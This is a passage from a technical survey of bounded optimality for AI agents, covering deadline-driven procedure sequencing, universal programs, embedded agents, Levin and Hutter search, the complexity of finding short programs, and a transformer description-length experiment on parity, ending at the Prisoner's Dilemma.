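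One remedy is metalevel rationality, which means picking, for each decision, the best combination of a computation and the action it leads to. In chess, a program with metalevel rationality would examine exactly those lines of play that lead to the best move it can find within the time limit. But working out which lines to examine also takes time, and is often harder than choosing the move. Approximations are still useful. Russell got good results by having a game-playing program estimate which computation would improve its decision most and do that one next. Russell and Subramanian point out that such approximations are not guaranteed to be optimal.

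Metalevel rationality and bounded optimality coincide if the designer builds the agent for a single decision in a single situation. They differ when one program has to handle many situations, because the best program may use a quick rule of thumb even though some other computation would have been better in each situation.

For an agent with unlimited computing power, choosing the best policy is the same as choosing the best action in every state. The forum post *Quick quiz* treats the two as different definitions of a rational agent once computation is limited. Suppose an agent has one minute to respond to a large random number. It earns 1 for typing the number's prime factors, 0.1 for passing and 0 for a wrong answer. The best action is always to type the factors. But if no program for the machine can find them within a minute, or guess them often enough to matter, the best program passes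 every time and so never takes the best action. Russell concludes that for a bounded system "there is no notion of rational action that makes sense", and that we can only ask how to configure the system so that it does well on average.

### Three procedures and an unknown deadline

Russell and Subramanian prove their results for a simple machine that runs a fixed sequence of decision procedures. When the deadline arrives, a signal makes the machine act on the best recommendation it has. The three procedures in the earlier example have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. With a known deadline, the best program is always a single procedure. Now suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds.

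The value of a sequence is the quality of the best finished recommendation, averaged over the possible deadlines. For example, running $r_1$ and then $r_2$ gives a recommendation of quality 0.2 from 2 to 7 seconds and one of quality 0.5 from 7 to 10 seconds. The deadline falls in these periods with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3.

| Sequence | Finishing times in seconds | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $r_1$ | 2 | $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$ |
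| $r_2$ | 5 | $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ |
| $r_3$ | 7 | $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$ |
| $r_1, r_2$ | 2, 7 | $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ |
| $r_1, r_3$ | 2, 9 | $0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.7 = 0.21$ |
| $r_2, r_3$ | 5, 12 | $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ |
| $r_1, r_2, r_3$ | 2, 7, 14 | $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ |

Four sequences tie at 0.25, and no sequence beats the best single procedure, because each procedure's quality is exactly 0.1 per second of running time. Running $r_1$ before $r_2$ provides an answer of quality 0.2 during the 5 seconds that $r_2$ takes, but this gain is equal to the loss from delaying the answer of quality 0.5 by 2 seconds.

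When the deadline is uniformly distributed, running a quick procedure before a slow one helps if the quick one has more quality per second and both can finish before the last possible deadline. If $r_1$ had a quality of 0.3, then running $r_1$ followed by $r_2$ would be worth 0.30, more than any single procedure.

The table lists only sequences in order of increasing quality, because a worse procedure that runs after a better one just delays whatever comes next. With 40 procedures, this still leaves $2^{40}$ subsets, or about a trillion. Russell and Subramanian avoid checking them all by building sequences one procedure at a time. Suppose a sequence ends with a procedure of quality $q_j$, and we add one of quality $q_i$ that finishes at time $\tau$. The value rises by

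$$(q_i - q_j)\,\Pr(\text{deadline after } \tau)$$

For each procedure and each finishing time, the algorithm stores only the best sequence found so far. It takes on the order of $n^2 L$ steps, where $n$ is the number of procedures and $L$ is their total running time. For 40 procedures that take 1, 2, 3, ..., 40 seconds, $L$ is 820 and the algorithm takes on the order of 1.3 million steps. The result is the best program for this machine, but only among sequences of the procedures the designer supplied.

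### Sorting the mail

Russell and Subramanian tested the method on a simulated mail sorter. The machine reads the postal code on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. It has to finish before the next letter arrives, or put the letter in a reject bin. Choosing the correct bin scores 1 and choosing a wrong bin scores 0. Rejecting a letter takes no time and scores at least as much as choosing a wrong bin.

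The sorter could choose from 40 neural networks, with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. Russell and Subramanian simulated these networks without building them, assuming that a network running for $\tau$ seconds reads the code correctly with probability $1 - e^{-0.9\tau}$. A one-second network is then 59% accurate, a three-second network 93% and a five-second network 99%.

They compared the optimal sequence of networks with the best single network and with two simpler choices. One was the network whose running time equals the average gap between letters, and the other was the network that would finish in 90% of cases. All four programs could reject letters. They based the example on an actual sorter, which used a single network.

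The optimal sequence and the best single network both performed best at about six letters a minute. At that rate, the optimal sequence produced about 7% more utility per second without extra hardware, because it had an answer ready more often. If the next letter arrives after two seconds, a three-second network has produced nothing, and the current letter goes to the reject bin. A sequence that starts with a one-second network can already choose a bin, with a 59% chance of being right. This is better if that choice has higher expected utility than a rejection.

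In a second test, the average gap between letters stayed at 20 seconds but the gaps became more irregular. The optimal sequence did about as well as before, and its lead over the best single network grew. Russell and Subramanian infer that an agent facing unpredictable demands should have several default behaviours of increasing sophistication. Their inference depends on the assumed accuracy curve, which rises steeply and then flattens, so quick networks achieve far more accuracy per second than slow ones. Another curve would change the 7% figure, and the advantage can disappear, as it does with the three procedures above.

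### Allowing for a faster machine

Strict bounded optimality is sensitive to small speedups. If replacing one instruction in the best program with a slightly faster one lets it meet a few more deadlines, the original program is no longer bounded optimal. When computer scientists study ordinary algorithms, they avoid this problem by ignoring constant factors in running time, and Russell and Subramanian do the same for agents.

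They call a program $p$ asymptotically bounded optimal if there are constants $k$ and $n_0$ such that, for every program $p'$ and every $n > n_0$,

$$V_{\min}(p, kM, n) \ge V_{\min}(p', M, n)$$

Here $kM$ is the machine $M$ made $k$ times faster, or with $k$ times as much memory, and $V_{\min}$ is the lowest score in any environment of complexity $n$. A second version of the definition compares average scores and leaves out $n_0$. In both versions, $p$ may run on $kM$ while the programs it is compared with run on $M$. Letting $p$ run $k$ times longer would not work, because these programs determine how long they compute.

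The usual notion of an optimal algorithm is a special case of asymptotic bounded optimality. An algorithm has the lowest possible order of running time for a problem exactly when it is asymptotically bounded optimal in an environment that rewards correct answers and gives smaller rewards for later ones. Allowing a constant factor $k$ also makes results less dependent on the machine. If a new processor needs twice as many instructions for the same work, doubling $k$ compensates for it. But no constant can compensate for a change of machine that squares the running time.

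### One program for every deadline

With this slack, a designer doesn't need to know the deadline. Russell and Subramanian construct a universal program that runs the best programs for fixed deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, one after another. None of the three procedures in the table finishes within one second, $r_1$ is best for two seconds and for four, and $r_3$ is best for eight. The universal program therefore runs $r_1$, then $r_1$ again, then $r_3$.

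This program can match any rival if its machine is four times as fast as the rival's. Each deadline on the list is twice the one before, so if the rival has $\tau$ seconds on the original machine, the next deadline is less than $2\tau$, and the programs up to and including that one take less than $4\tau$ seconds in total. On the faster machine, they finish in less than $\tau$ seconds. If the component programs are themselves only asymptotically optimal and need a machine 10 times as fast, the whole program needs one 40 times as fast.

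The factor of four makes a large difference in the example. With a deadline somewhere in the next 10 seconds, the universal program is worth only 0.16 on the original machine, because $r_3$ would finish after 11 seconds. The best sequence is worth 0.25. On the faster machine, the universal program finishes $r_1$ after half a second and $r_3$ after 2.75 seconds, so it is worth about 0.55. But running $r_3$ alone on the faster machine is worth about 0.58, so the universal program does better only when the program it is compared with runs on the slower machine.

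The program also needs a rule for when to stop. If a signal marks the deadline, the program can act when the signal arrives. If each second of computation instead lowers utility by a fixed amount, Russell and Subramanian have to supply the program with the quality that the best program for that rate would reach, so that it can stop once it matches that quality. In the mail sorter, where the arrival of the next letter is the signal, the universal program on a machine four times as fast had higher throughput and accuracy than the optimal sequences on the original machine, across the whole range of arrival rates.

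This independence from timing makes universal programs useful as components. A designer can first decide how the parts of a larger system fit together and then divide the available time between them. When the parts form a tree with a limited number of branches at each point, computing this division takes time proportional to the size of the system.

Russell and Subramanian say that they would be happy with such a program "unless k were enormous", but the definition sets no limit on $k$. In chess, a program that finds the best move but takes $10^{50}$ times too long would finish on time on a machine $10^{50}$ times as fast, so it qualifies under the version that compares average scores. AIXItl's slowdown of $2^l$ is also a constant once $l$ is fixed. Under the version that compares worst scores, every program qualifies if the environments never exceed some level of complexity, as in chess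 on an ordinary board, because we can set $n_0$ above that level. A proof of asymptotic bounded optimality is therefore informative only if it gives a value of $k$ (and of $n_0$), as the proof for the universal program does.

### Naming the target and reaching it

The standard objection to bounded optimality is that it defines a goal but not a way to reach it. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP*, grants that it removes the arbitrariness of other accounts of limited rationality, such as accepting any result above a chosen level. But it is hard to apply, because the designer has to search over algorithms.

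Russell and Subramanian concede much of this. They expect strict bounded optimality to be difficult to achieve for larger classes of programs, and the designs to be "rather arcane". They reply that we can begin with simple machines and simple environments, find the best program there, prove that it is best, and then extend the results. Russell gave the same answer in 2017. Russell and Subramanian also expect learning to find much of the detail, as in their theorem about learning a nearly optimal sequence. They argue that such results apply directly to practice, since a bounded-optimal program is by definition one that behaves well on a real machine.

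The mail sorter supports the first part of this reply. But its designer arranges 40 given procedures whose speed and accuracy are known, which is very different from searching all the programs that fit in 8 megabytes. The results don't show how to get from the first task to the second. The objection doesn't refute the definition, though, because knowing that the right question is about programs and not single actions is useful even when nobody can find the best program.

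Kawaguchi responds by choosing an easier target. In the problems he studies, an agent has to learn by trial how its actions change the state of the world. The usual guarantee is that the agent will behave nearly optimally after a number of steps polynomial in the size of the problem, but this may be longer than the agent's lifetime. Kawaguchi instead compares the agent with what it could achieve using the most accurate model it could learn from $h$ more observations of each action in each state.

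Kawaguchi's algorithm acts as if the next $h$ observations of an action will all show the best possible outcome. If an agent has tried an action 8 times and reached the best state twice, it treats the chance of success as 4 in 10 with $h = 2$, and as 10 in 16 with $h = 8$. After 800 tries and 200 successes, even $h = 8$ raises the estimate only from 25% to about 26%. A small $h$ therefore ends deliberate exploration early. On a standard problem with five states, averaged over 1,000 runs, the algorithm earned more than four older methods. Kawaguchi limits the agent's experience and doesn't look for the best program under a limit on computing time.

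### When has a bounded agent converged?

In the mail sorter, learning takes place before the machine starts work. Russell and Subramanian foresaw a difficulty for agents that learn while they act. If the program is too small for its world, there may be no stable best configuration, and the agent will have to keep rewriting itself as its current version becomes obsolete. It is then unclear what it would mean to finish learning.

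Abel, Barreto and colleagues propose two answers in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (2023). They define a bounded agent by a finite set of internal states, a starting state, a rule that chooses an action in each state, and a rule that updates the state after each action and observation. The state includes everything in the agent that can change, such as memory and learned parameters. An agent's size is its number of states, so an agent with $b$ bits of memory has a size of at most $2^b$. The definition limits memory, but not program length or the time an update takes.

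Their first definition concerns behaviour. Let $c_i$ be the smallest number of states that is enough, whatever has happened in the first $i$ steps, for some agent to reproduce everything this agent may still do in its environment. The agent's behaviour has converged once $c_i$ can no longer fall. For example, an agent might try each of two slot machines ten times and then play the better one forever. At first it needs states to count its attempts and record the results. After twenty rounds, an agent with a single state could reproduce its behaviour.

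Their second definition concerns performance, such as expected future reward with later rewards discounted. Each time the agent returns to an internal state, we compare its performance with that on an earlier visit. The largest difference that can still occur after step $i$ is called the distortion, and performance has converged once the distortion stops falling. If the agent's observations fully reveal the state of the environment, and the agent always remembers its latest observation, the distortion is zero from the start. The distortion may never reach zero if the agent doesn't have enough memory to distinguish its observations.

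Abel and colleagues prove that an agent's behaviour can converge before or after its performance does. Suppose an agent with one state always takes the same action, in a world that gives no reward for 1,000 rounds and then a reward of 1 in every round. Its behaviour has converged at the start, but its expected discounted reward keeps rising until the rewards begin. In a world that always gives the same reward, an agent that experiments for 1,000 rounds and then settles on one action has constant performance from the start, but its behaviour converges only when it stops experimenting.

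Both limits exist for every bounded agent in every environment. The limit for behaviour exists because $c_i$ is a whole number that never rises and can't go below 1, so it can fall only finitely often. The behaviour of every bounded agent therefore converges, even if the agent never stops learning. The agent in the earlier example with room for one block of random bits has to relearn each block forever, yet it converges in this sense because the relearning is part of how its state changes. The limiting size is more informative than the existence of a limit, since it is 1 for an agent that settles on one action and larger for one that keeps relearning.

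Some familiar results are also hard to carry over to finite agents. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state, provably converges if its adjustments shrink over time in the right way. Abel and colleagues say it is unclear how to arrange this with finitely many internal states. They also leave open how to efficiently estimate the limiting size or distortion of an actual agent.

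### When the world runs the program

All these definitions treat the agent's machine as separate from the world. In reality, someone can unplug the machine, damage its memory or install a faster processor. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) therefore defines the best program for an agent that is computed by its environment.

The first stage of the definition combines bounded optimality with Legg's measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's score over environments, giving simpler ones more weight, as AIXI does. The agent has at most $l$ bits for its code and memory together and $t$ steps per action, and it may replace its own program at every step. No general method can find the best such agent, but that agent would be computable. The second stage lets the environment read and change the agent's code and memory. No agent can then do as well as every other in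 all environments, because for each agent some environment always gives it a reward of 0 and gives every other agent 1.

In the last stage, the environment also runs the agent's program. There is then no need for a separate time limit $t$, because the environment determines how much computation the agent gets. Actions and observations disappear from the formula too, since both are just changes in the world. Let $\pi_i$ be the contents of the agent's part of the world at step $i$, and $\pi_{1:i}$ the sequence of these contents up to step $i$. The value of a history is

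$$V(\pi_{1:i-1}) = \sum_{\pi_i} \rho(\pi_i \mid \pi_{1:i-1})\,\big[\gamma_i\, u(\pi_{1:i}) + V(\pi_{1:i})\big]$$

Here $\rho$ is the probability that the environment produces $\pi_i$ next, $u$ is the utility of the history so far, and $\gamma_i$ is the weight given to utility at step $i$. The best agent is the starting program of at most $l$ bits with the highest value:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{|\pi_1| \le l} V(\pi_1)$$

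Orseau and Ring add the length limit because, when nothing is known about the environment, the best program might otherwise be infinitely long. They interpret the limit, $l$, as the number of bits that programmers are prepared to write. The limit applies only to the starting program, which may grow once the environment starts running it. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a finite environment would make the limit unnecessary.

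One example uses Conway's Game of Life. The agent starts as a square of $l$ cells, and its utility is 1 for as long as a particular pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy the heart. The best starting square is the one whose heart survives longest on average, so it may have to detect and avoid gliders. The agent may drift away from its original cells, or its boundary with the rest of the world may disappear.

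Such an agent can in principle predict changes to its own code or hardware, which AIXI and AIXItl cannot. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) adopts the framework because it is more realistic than AIXI, which assumes perfect memory, vast computing power and no ability to modify itself.

The main criticism is that the definition assumes too little to yield much theory. For this reason, *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* doubts that the framework is a useful theory of intelligence, though it accepts that the framework seems to capture every problem of embedded agents. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* objects that the framework gives no way to compute $\rho$, because it assumes nothing about how the agent observes its environment. Orseau and Ring admit that "we greatly lack insight into ρ", and that for narrow tasks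 their framework may be a step backward from bounded optimality, since it makes an agent's actions harder to reason about.

The criticism seems right. Russell and Subramanian could calculate the best sequence of procedures because they assumed that the world never alters the machine and that the running times and the distribution of deadlines are known. We could describe the same situation with a suitable $\rho$, but the calculation would still depend on those assumptions, which the general equation does not provide.

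Self-reference is a further problem, because an embedded agent that calculates the effects of its actions also changes the world by calculating. Orseau and Ring avoid this problem by scoring each starting program on what would happen if the world ran it, so the best program handles self-reference as well as it needs to. This defines the best program but doesn't help anyone write it. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on agents that modify themselves and treat their future versions as an ordinary part of the environment. In their model, which uses formal logic, one naive way of reasoning lets an agent put off an important task forever.

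## How hard is it to find the best short program?

A designer who accepts bounded optimality as the goal still has to find the best program. If programs are limited to $l$ bits and $t$ steps per action, the designer can find it by running every candidate, but this takes about $2^l$ runs on each test environment, so each extra bit doubles the work. A faster method would have to skip most of the candidates without missing the best one.

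### Levin's universal search

In 1973 Leonid Levin published a way to search through all programs without first setting a limit on their length or running time. It works for tasks whose solutions are quick to check. In factoring, for example, finding two numbers whose product is a given $x$ may take a long time, but anyone can check a proposed pair quickly by multiplying.

*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes a version with the same phases as the search behind Schmidhuber's speed prior. In phase $i$, every program $p$ of at most $i$ bits runs for $2^{i-|p|}$ steps. Whenever a program prints a candidate solution, the search checks it and counts the check towards that program's steps. The search stops at the first correct solution.

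Phase $i$ takes at most $2^i$ steps, because the weights $2^{-|p|}$ add up to at most 1. A program $p$ that needs $t$ steps to print and check a solution succeeds no later than phase $|p| + \log_2 t$, rounded up. The phases up to that point take fewer than $4 \cdot 2^{|p|} \cdot t$ steps in total. This holds for every program that solves the task, so the search takes fewer than four times the lowest value of $2^{|p|} \cdot t$ among those programs.

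Suppose three programs can solve a task:

| Program | Length in bits | Steps, with the check | Succeeds in phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries every answer in turn | 4 | 1,000,000 | 24 |
| Uses a cleverer method | 10 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Prints a stored answer | 30 | 100 | 37 |

The search ends in phase 20, after at most $2^{21}$ steps, or about 2.1 million. That is about 2,000 times as many as the 10-bit program needs by itself. But running every program of up to 30 bits for a million steps each could take $2 \times 10^{15}$ steps.

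The factor $2^{|p|}$ doesn't depend on the size of the number to be factored, so no other factoring method can beat Levin search by more than a constant factor. But if the best factoring program has 1,000 bits, the bound allows Levin search to take $10^{301}$ times as long.

Hutter uses a simpler scheme, due to Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, to show how misleading such constants can be. The first program on a list gets every second step, the second gets every second remaining step, and so on, so program number $k$ runs about $2^k$ times slower than it would alone. A 10-bit program comes after about a thousand shorter strings, so the scheme slows it by a factor of more than $2^{1000}$. Levin search is itself a program on the list, so the scheme is only a constant factor slower than Levin search. But if Levin search takes 100 bits to write, that constant is at least $2^{2^{100}}$.

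Levin search needs a way to check each program's output, since a program can print anything. It can look for an agent program that scores at least 0.9 on a fixed set of test episodes, because a designer can check that score. It can't look directly for the best agent program, because no quick test can show that a score is the best possible. Hutter lists reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, among the problems that don't fit Levin search.

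### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Hutter's own algorithm needs no check on answers and avoids the factor $2^{|p|}$ on the main running time. It starts from a program $p^*$ that is correct but possibly slow, and divides its computing time among three processes:

- A tenth goes to a search through all proofs in a formal system. Whenever a proof shows that some program $p$ computes the same function as $p^*$ and always finishes within a time bound $t_p$, the algorithm adds $p$ to a list.
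- Another tenth goes to calculating the time bounds of the listed programs for the current input $x$.
- The rest goes to running the program with the lowest bound so far, for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, until it finishes. If a program with a lower bound turns up, the algorithm switches to it at the next restart.

For every program $p$ that has such a proof, the total time is at most

$$5\,t_p(x) + d_p \cdot \text{time}(t_p(x)) + c_p$$

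where $\text{time}(t_p(x))$ is how long it takes to calculate the bound. The constants $d_p$ and $c_p$ depend on $p$ but not on $x$. Most of the cost is in $c_p$, the time needed to reach the proof. For a proof of $L$ bits, it is of the order $40 \cdot 2^{L+1} \cdot L^2$, which is about $10^{309}$ steps when $L$ is 1,000.

Suppose $p^*$ takes $n^3$ steps on inputs of size $n$, and a faster program with a 1,000-bit proof takes $n^2$. Hutter's algorithm is guaranteed to run faster than $p^*$ only when $n$ exceeds about $10^{103}$. On a long series of inputs, it can store the proofs it finds, so it incurs this delay only once.

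Hutter's example is matrix multiplication. The schoolbook method takes about $2n^3$ steps. Given only that method, Hutter's algorithm takes at most about five times as long as any provably faster method on large enough matrices, including methods nobody knew in 2002. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released a method that takes roughly $n^{2.25}$ steps, with a machine-checked proof. If Hutter's formal system can express the proof, his algorithm would eventually have found this method, though only after an absurdly long delay.

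The guarantee requires a proof that $p$ is correct and a proof that it meets its time bound. It therefore excludes programs that work well for reasons nobody can prove, and it does not apply to problems without a precise definition. If a program has no time bound that is quick to calculate, the algorithm can use the actual running time as the bound, but the factor then rises from 5 to $5 + d_p$, where $d_p$ is exponential in the program's length. Some restriction of this kind is unavoidable, because Blum's speed-up theorem shows that for some problems every program has a much faster alternative, so there is no fastest program.

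Starting the algorithm from the shortest program that is provably equivalent to $p^*$ gives a program that is only a fixed number of bits longer and still meets the theorem's time bound. On large enough inputs, a tight length limit therefore need not make a program more than about five times slower than its provable rivals. Stored tables can still be useful, because $c_p$ is far larger than any number of steps a real agent could take.

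Finding the best agent program for a finite set of test episodes, within $l$ bits and $t$ steps, is a well-defined problem. Trying every candidate solves it, so that search could serve as $p^*$ in Hutter's algorithm. The algorithm would then match any provable shortcut, but such a shortcut may not exist.

### Finding the shortest program that fits the data

Complexity theorists call a method fast if its running time is at most polynomial in the size of the problem. A problem is in P if a fast method solves it, and in NP if a fast method can check a proposed solution. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give fast methods for every problem in NP. Most theorists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody had proved it by December 2026, according to the blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026).

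Ko (1990), in *On the Complexity of Learning Minimum Time-Bounded Turing Machines*, studied two problems about short programs. The first is to decide whether some program of at most $s$ bits prints a given string within $t$ steps. The second is to decide whether some program within the same limits accepts every string on one given list and rejects every string on another. The second problem is closer to the one an agent designer faces. If an agent has two actions, the lists could contain the histories after which each action is right.

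Both problems are in NP, because we can check a proposed program by running it for $t$ steps on each string. Ko could not prove that they are NP-hard, and showed why such a proof would need an unusual method. Most proofs in complexity theory still work if every program can consult the same oracle, but with some oracles these problems are not NP-hard.

Three decades later, *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (Hirahara, 2022) gave one for the second problem. The proof hides a secret bit in each example by splitting it into several pieces and locking each piece with its own long random string. The task is to recover the bit, and only certain groups of pieces are enough.

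Suppose a secret is split into four pieces, and reading each piece requires a different random string of 1,000 bits. Either pieces 1 and 2 or pieces 2, 3 and 4 reveal the secret. A program that stores strings 1 and 2 needs about 2,000 bits, plus a fixed part, and one that stores strings 2, 3 and 4 needs about 3,000, so the shortest program stores the strings for the smallest sufficient group. Finding that group is NP-hard when there are many pieces and complicated rules about which groups are sufficient. Most of the proof shows that no short program can read the pieces without in effect containing their strings.

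The result also covers approximation. It is NP-hard to distinguish the case where some fast program of $s$ bits gets every example right from the case where no program of up to $s \cdot n^{\varepsilon}$ bits, even one with unlimited running time, does noticeably better than guessing. Here $n$ is the length of each input, and $\varepsilon$ falls slowly towards 0 as $n$ grows. It is easy to find some program that fits the examples, by solving a set of linear equations, but hard to tell whether a short one exists.

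So no fast method can find the shortest fitting program, or one nearly as short, for every set of examples, unless fast randomised methods can solve every problem in NP. But Hirahara built his hard examples to hide their structure, and a designer's own data may be much easier. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) points out that current tools often solve practical cases of NP-complete problems well, and treats NP-completeness as a reason to try other approaches instead of giving up.

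Restricting the designer to much simpler programs may not help, even if they are finite automata, which have a fixed number of states and no other memory. Pitt and Warmuth show in *The Minimum Consistent DFA Problem Cannot be Approximated within any Polynomial* that, if P and NP differ, no fast method can guarantee finding an automaton that fits the data and whose number of states is within a fixed power, such as the square or cube, of the smallest possible number.

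### Does the search have to take exponential time?

NP-hardness doesn't show that a search must take about $2^l$ runs. Even if P and NP differ, the best method might take more than polynomial time but still be far faster than trying every program. Theorists have ruled out such methods for many problems by assuming the exponential-time hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of simple logical conditions on $n$ yes-or-no variables, takes time exponential in $n$.

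In October 2026 OpenAI proved that the hypothesis is false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of the new method, up to a polynomial factor, as

$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than $n$. Hardness results that relied on the hypothesis, including two earlier ones about smallest circuits that Hirahara cites, have lost their support. The problems may still be hard.

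The new method doesn't speed up every problem in NP, because translating a problem into 3-SAT can add many variables. This seems to apply to program search. The standard translation needs variables for every step of the program's run, so looking for a 100-bit program that runs for a million steps involves at least a million variables, and trying all $2^{100}$ programs would be quicker.

Ko's first problem, about printing a single string, has gone unclassified for longer. Hirahara proves that a version is NP-hard in which some of the string's bits are blank and the program may print either bit in each blank. When Hirahara wrote in 2022, nobody had proved the problem NP-hard for complete strings. The October 2026 survey *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* links the difficulty of such problems to some of the most fundamental open questions in theoretical computer science.

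The minimum circuit size problem is similar. Given a complete lookup table for a yes-or-no function, we must decide whether a circuit with at most $s$ gates computes it. Whether this problem is NP-complete has been open since the 1970s. Ilango gives evidence that it is by proving a version of the claim with a random oracle, in *SAT Reduces to the Minimum Circuit Size Problem with a Random Oracle*.

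Rough approximation is probably not NP-complete. Allender and Hirahara, in *New Insights on the (Non)-Hardness of Circuit Minimization and Related Problems*, show that if certain basic tools of cryptography exist, estimating circuit size or time-bounded complexity to within a factor of almost $n$ is neither in P nor NP-complete. Mazor and Pass (2026), in *Gap MCSP is not (Levin) NP-complete in Obfustopia*, use stronger cryptographic assumptions to show that some approximate versions can't be proved NP-hard by the usual kind of proof, which also translates solutions between problems. These results don't make the designer's task easier, since a problem can be too hard to solve without being NP-complete.

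### Short programs and secure encryption

These basic tools are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Multiplying two large primes is a likely example. Private-key encryption and digital signatures are possible only if one-way functions exist, and nobody has proved that they do.

Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, prove that one-way functions exist exactly when time-bounded complexity $K^t$ is "mildly hard-on-average", for any polynomial time limit $t$ at least slightly above the length of the string. "Mildly hard-on-average" means that, for each large enough length $n$, every fast randomised method gets $K^t(x)$ wrong on at least a small share of strings, such as one in $n^3$.

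One half of the proof builds a one-way function from the problem of finding short programs. The function takes a number $k$ and a string of bits, runs the first $k$ bits as a program for $t$ steps, and outputs $k$ together with the program's output. Inverting it on $k$ and a string $z$ means finding a $k$-bit program that prints $z$ within $t$ steps. Anyone who could do this reliably could try $k = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$ and stop at the first success, which would give both $K^t(z)$ and a shortest program.

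The other half uses pseudorandom generators, which exist if one-way functions do. Suppose a generator stretches a random 1,000-bit seed into 2,000 bits that no fast method can distinguish from coin tosses. A program can print the output from the seed and the generator's code, so if the code takes 100 bits, the output has a complexity of at most 1,100. Nearly all 2,000-bit strings have a complexity close to 2,000, so a fast method that always computed $K^t$ could distinguish the generator's outputs from coin tosses. A method that sometimes errs might fail on exactly those outputs, which are very rare among all strings, so Liu and Pass construct a generator whose outputs are too varied for the errors to cover.

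A designer who trusts modern encryption should therefore not expect a fast method that finds the shortest program for nearly every string. The generator's outputs have short programs, but no fast method can detect that they do. An agent whose observations are encrypted would face this problem.

The theorem averages over all strings of a given length, nearly all of which have no short description, so it doesn't show that ordinary data is hard to compress. For a random 1,000-bit string, estimating the length of its shortest description as 1,000 bits is within about ten bits of the truth 99.9% of the time. The difficulty lies in the exceptions, although Liu and Pass also show that a fast method only slightly better than this trivial estimate could break one-way functions. Even if one-way functions didn't exist, methods that work for most random strings might still fail on the structured ones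 a designer cares about.

Hirahara's theorem is about worst-case hardness, while Liu and Pass's is about average-case hardness, and nobody knows how to derive the second kind of hardness from the first. According to *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024), Liu and Pass came closer to connecting them in 2021 with a related problem that is NP-complete under randomised reductions and whose average-case hardness is equivalent to the existence of one-way functions.

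The difficulty also depends on how much extra length a designer can tolerate. In *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, Hirahara and Nanashima (2026) consider estimating the length of the shortest program that agrees with most examples from an unknown source. The number $a$ measures how much outside help it takes to generate the examples. Estimating the length within a factor slightly smaller than $a$ is hard on average exactly when some problem in NP is. Estimating it within a factor of a constant times $a$ is hard on average exactly when one-way functions exist. Closing the narrow gap between these two factors would show that average-case hardness in NP is enough for cryptography.

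### An experiment with transformers

Machine learning usually adjusts the numerical weights of a neural network in small steps that improve a score, rather than searching through programs. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025), Shaw, Cohan and colleagues investigated whether a score could make this process favour short programs. They used transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

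Their score is a total description length, in bits. It adds the length of a description of the model to the length of a description of the correct answers given the model's predictions:

$$-\log_2 \alpha(h) - \log_2 p(Y \mid X, h)$$

Here $\alpha(h)$ is the weight assigned in advance to the model $h$, and $p(Y \mid X, h)$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answers $Y$ for the inputs $X$. For 100 yes-or-no questions, the second part takes 100 bits if the model gives each correct answer a probability of one half, and no bits if it gives each a probability of one.

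The result depends on how we choose $\alpha$. Shaw and colleagues prove that suitable choices exist for transformers. With such a choice, as the network's layers and input window grow, the lowest achievable total comes within a constant of the best total any computable scheme of this kind could reach, whatever the data. They prove this by constructing a transformer that simulates a universal machine. Most of its weights act as a fixed interpreter, and extra input tokens hold the program, so the model's description is about as long as the program.

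The first scheme is no use for training, so the paper proves the same guarantee for a second one, which allows improvement in small steps and gives short descriptions to networks whose weights cluster around a few shared values. Both guarantees apply only to the lowest possible total, and they hold only up to a constant that could matter for any real data set.

The test task was parity, deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. Transformers can learn this for strings of the lengths they train on but usually fail on longer ones. Shaw and colleagues constructed by hand a set of weights that has a short description and computes parity, and used it as a second starting point for training.

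| Starting weights | Training score | Model description in bits | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Prediction error only | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Built by hand | Description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The hand-built solution scores much better. Its description is over 3,000 times shorter, and it is the only solution that works on longer strings. Standard training from random weights didn't find it, and what training did find was only a little better than guessing on those strings.

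The hardness theorems don't explain this failure. A program for parity only has to remember one bit and flip it whenever the input bit is 1, so in a convenient programming language even a search through all short programs would soon find it. The failure seems to come from training in small steps. Shaw and colleagues found that in a simpler network, which only had to copy its input, training had merged the clusters of weights into a single broad one, whereas the hand-built solution kept several narrow clusters and had a much shorter description.

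## What changes when bounded agents play against each other?

Reducing the set of programs available to an agent acting alone can never raise the best score it could reach. In a game, a limit can raise that score because it also restricts the other players, and cooperating is safer with a player that can't carry out a betrayal.

The standard test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice, and each earns the following reward:

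| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

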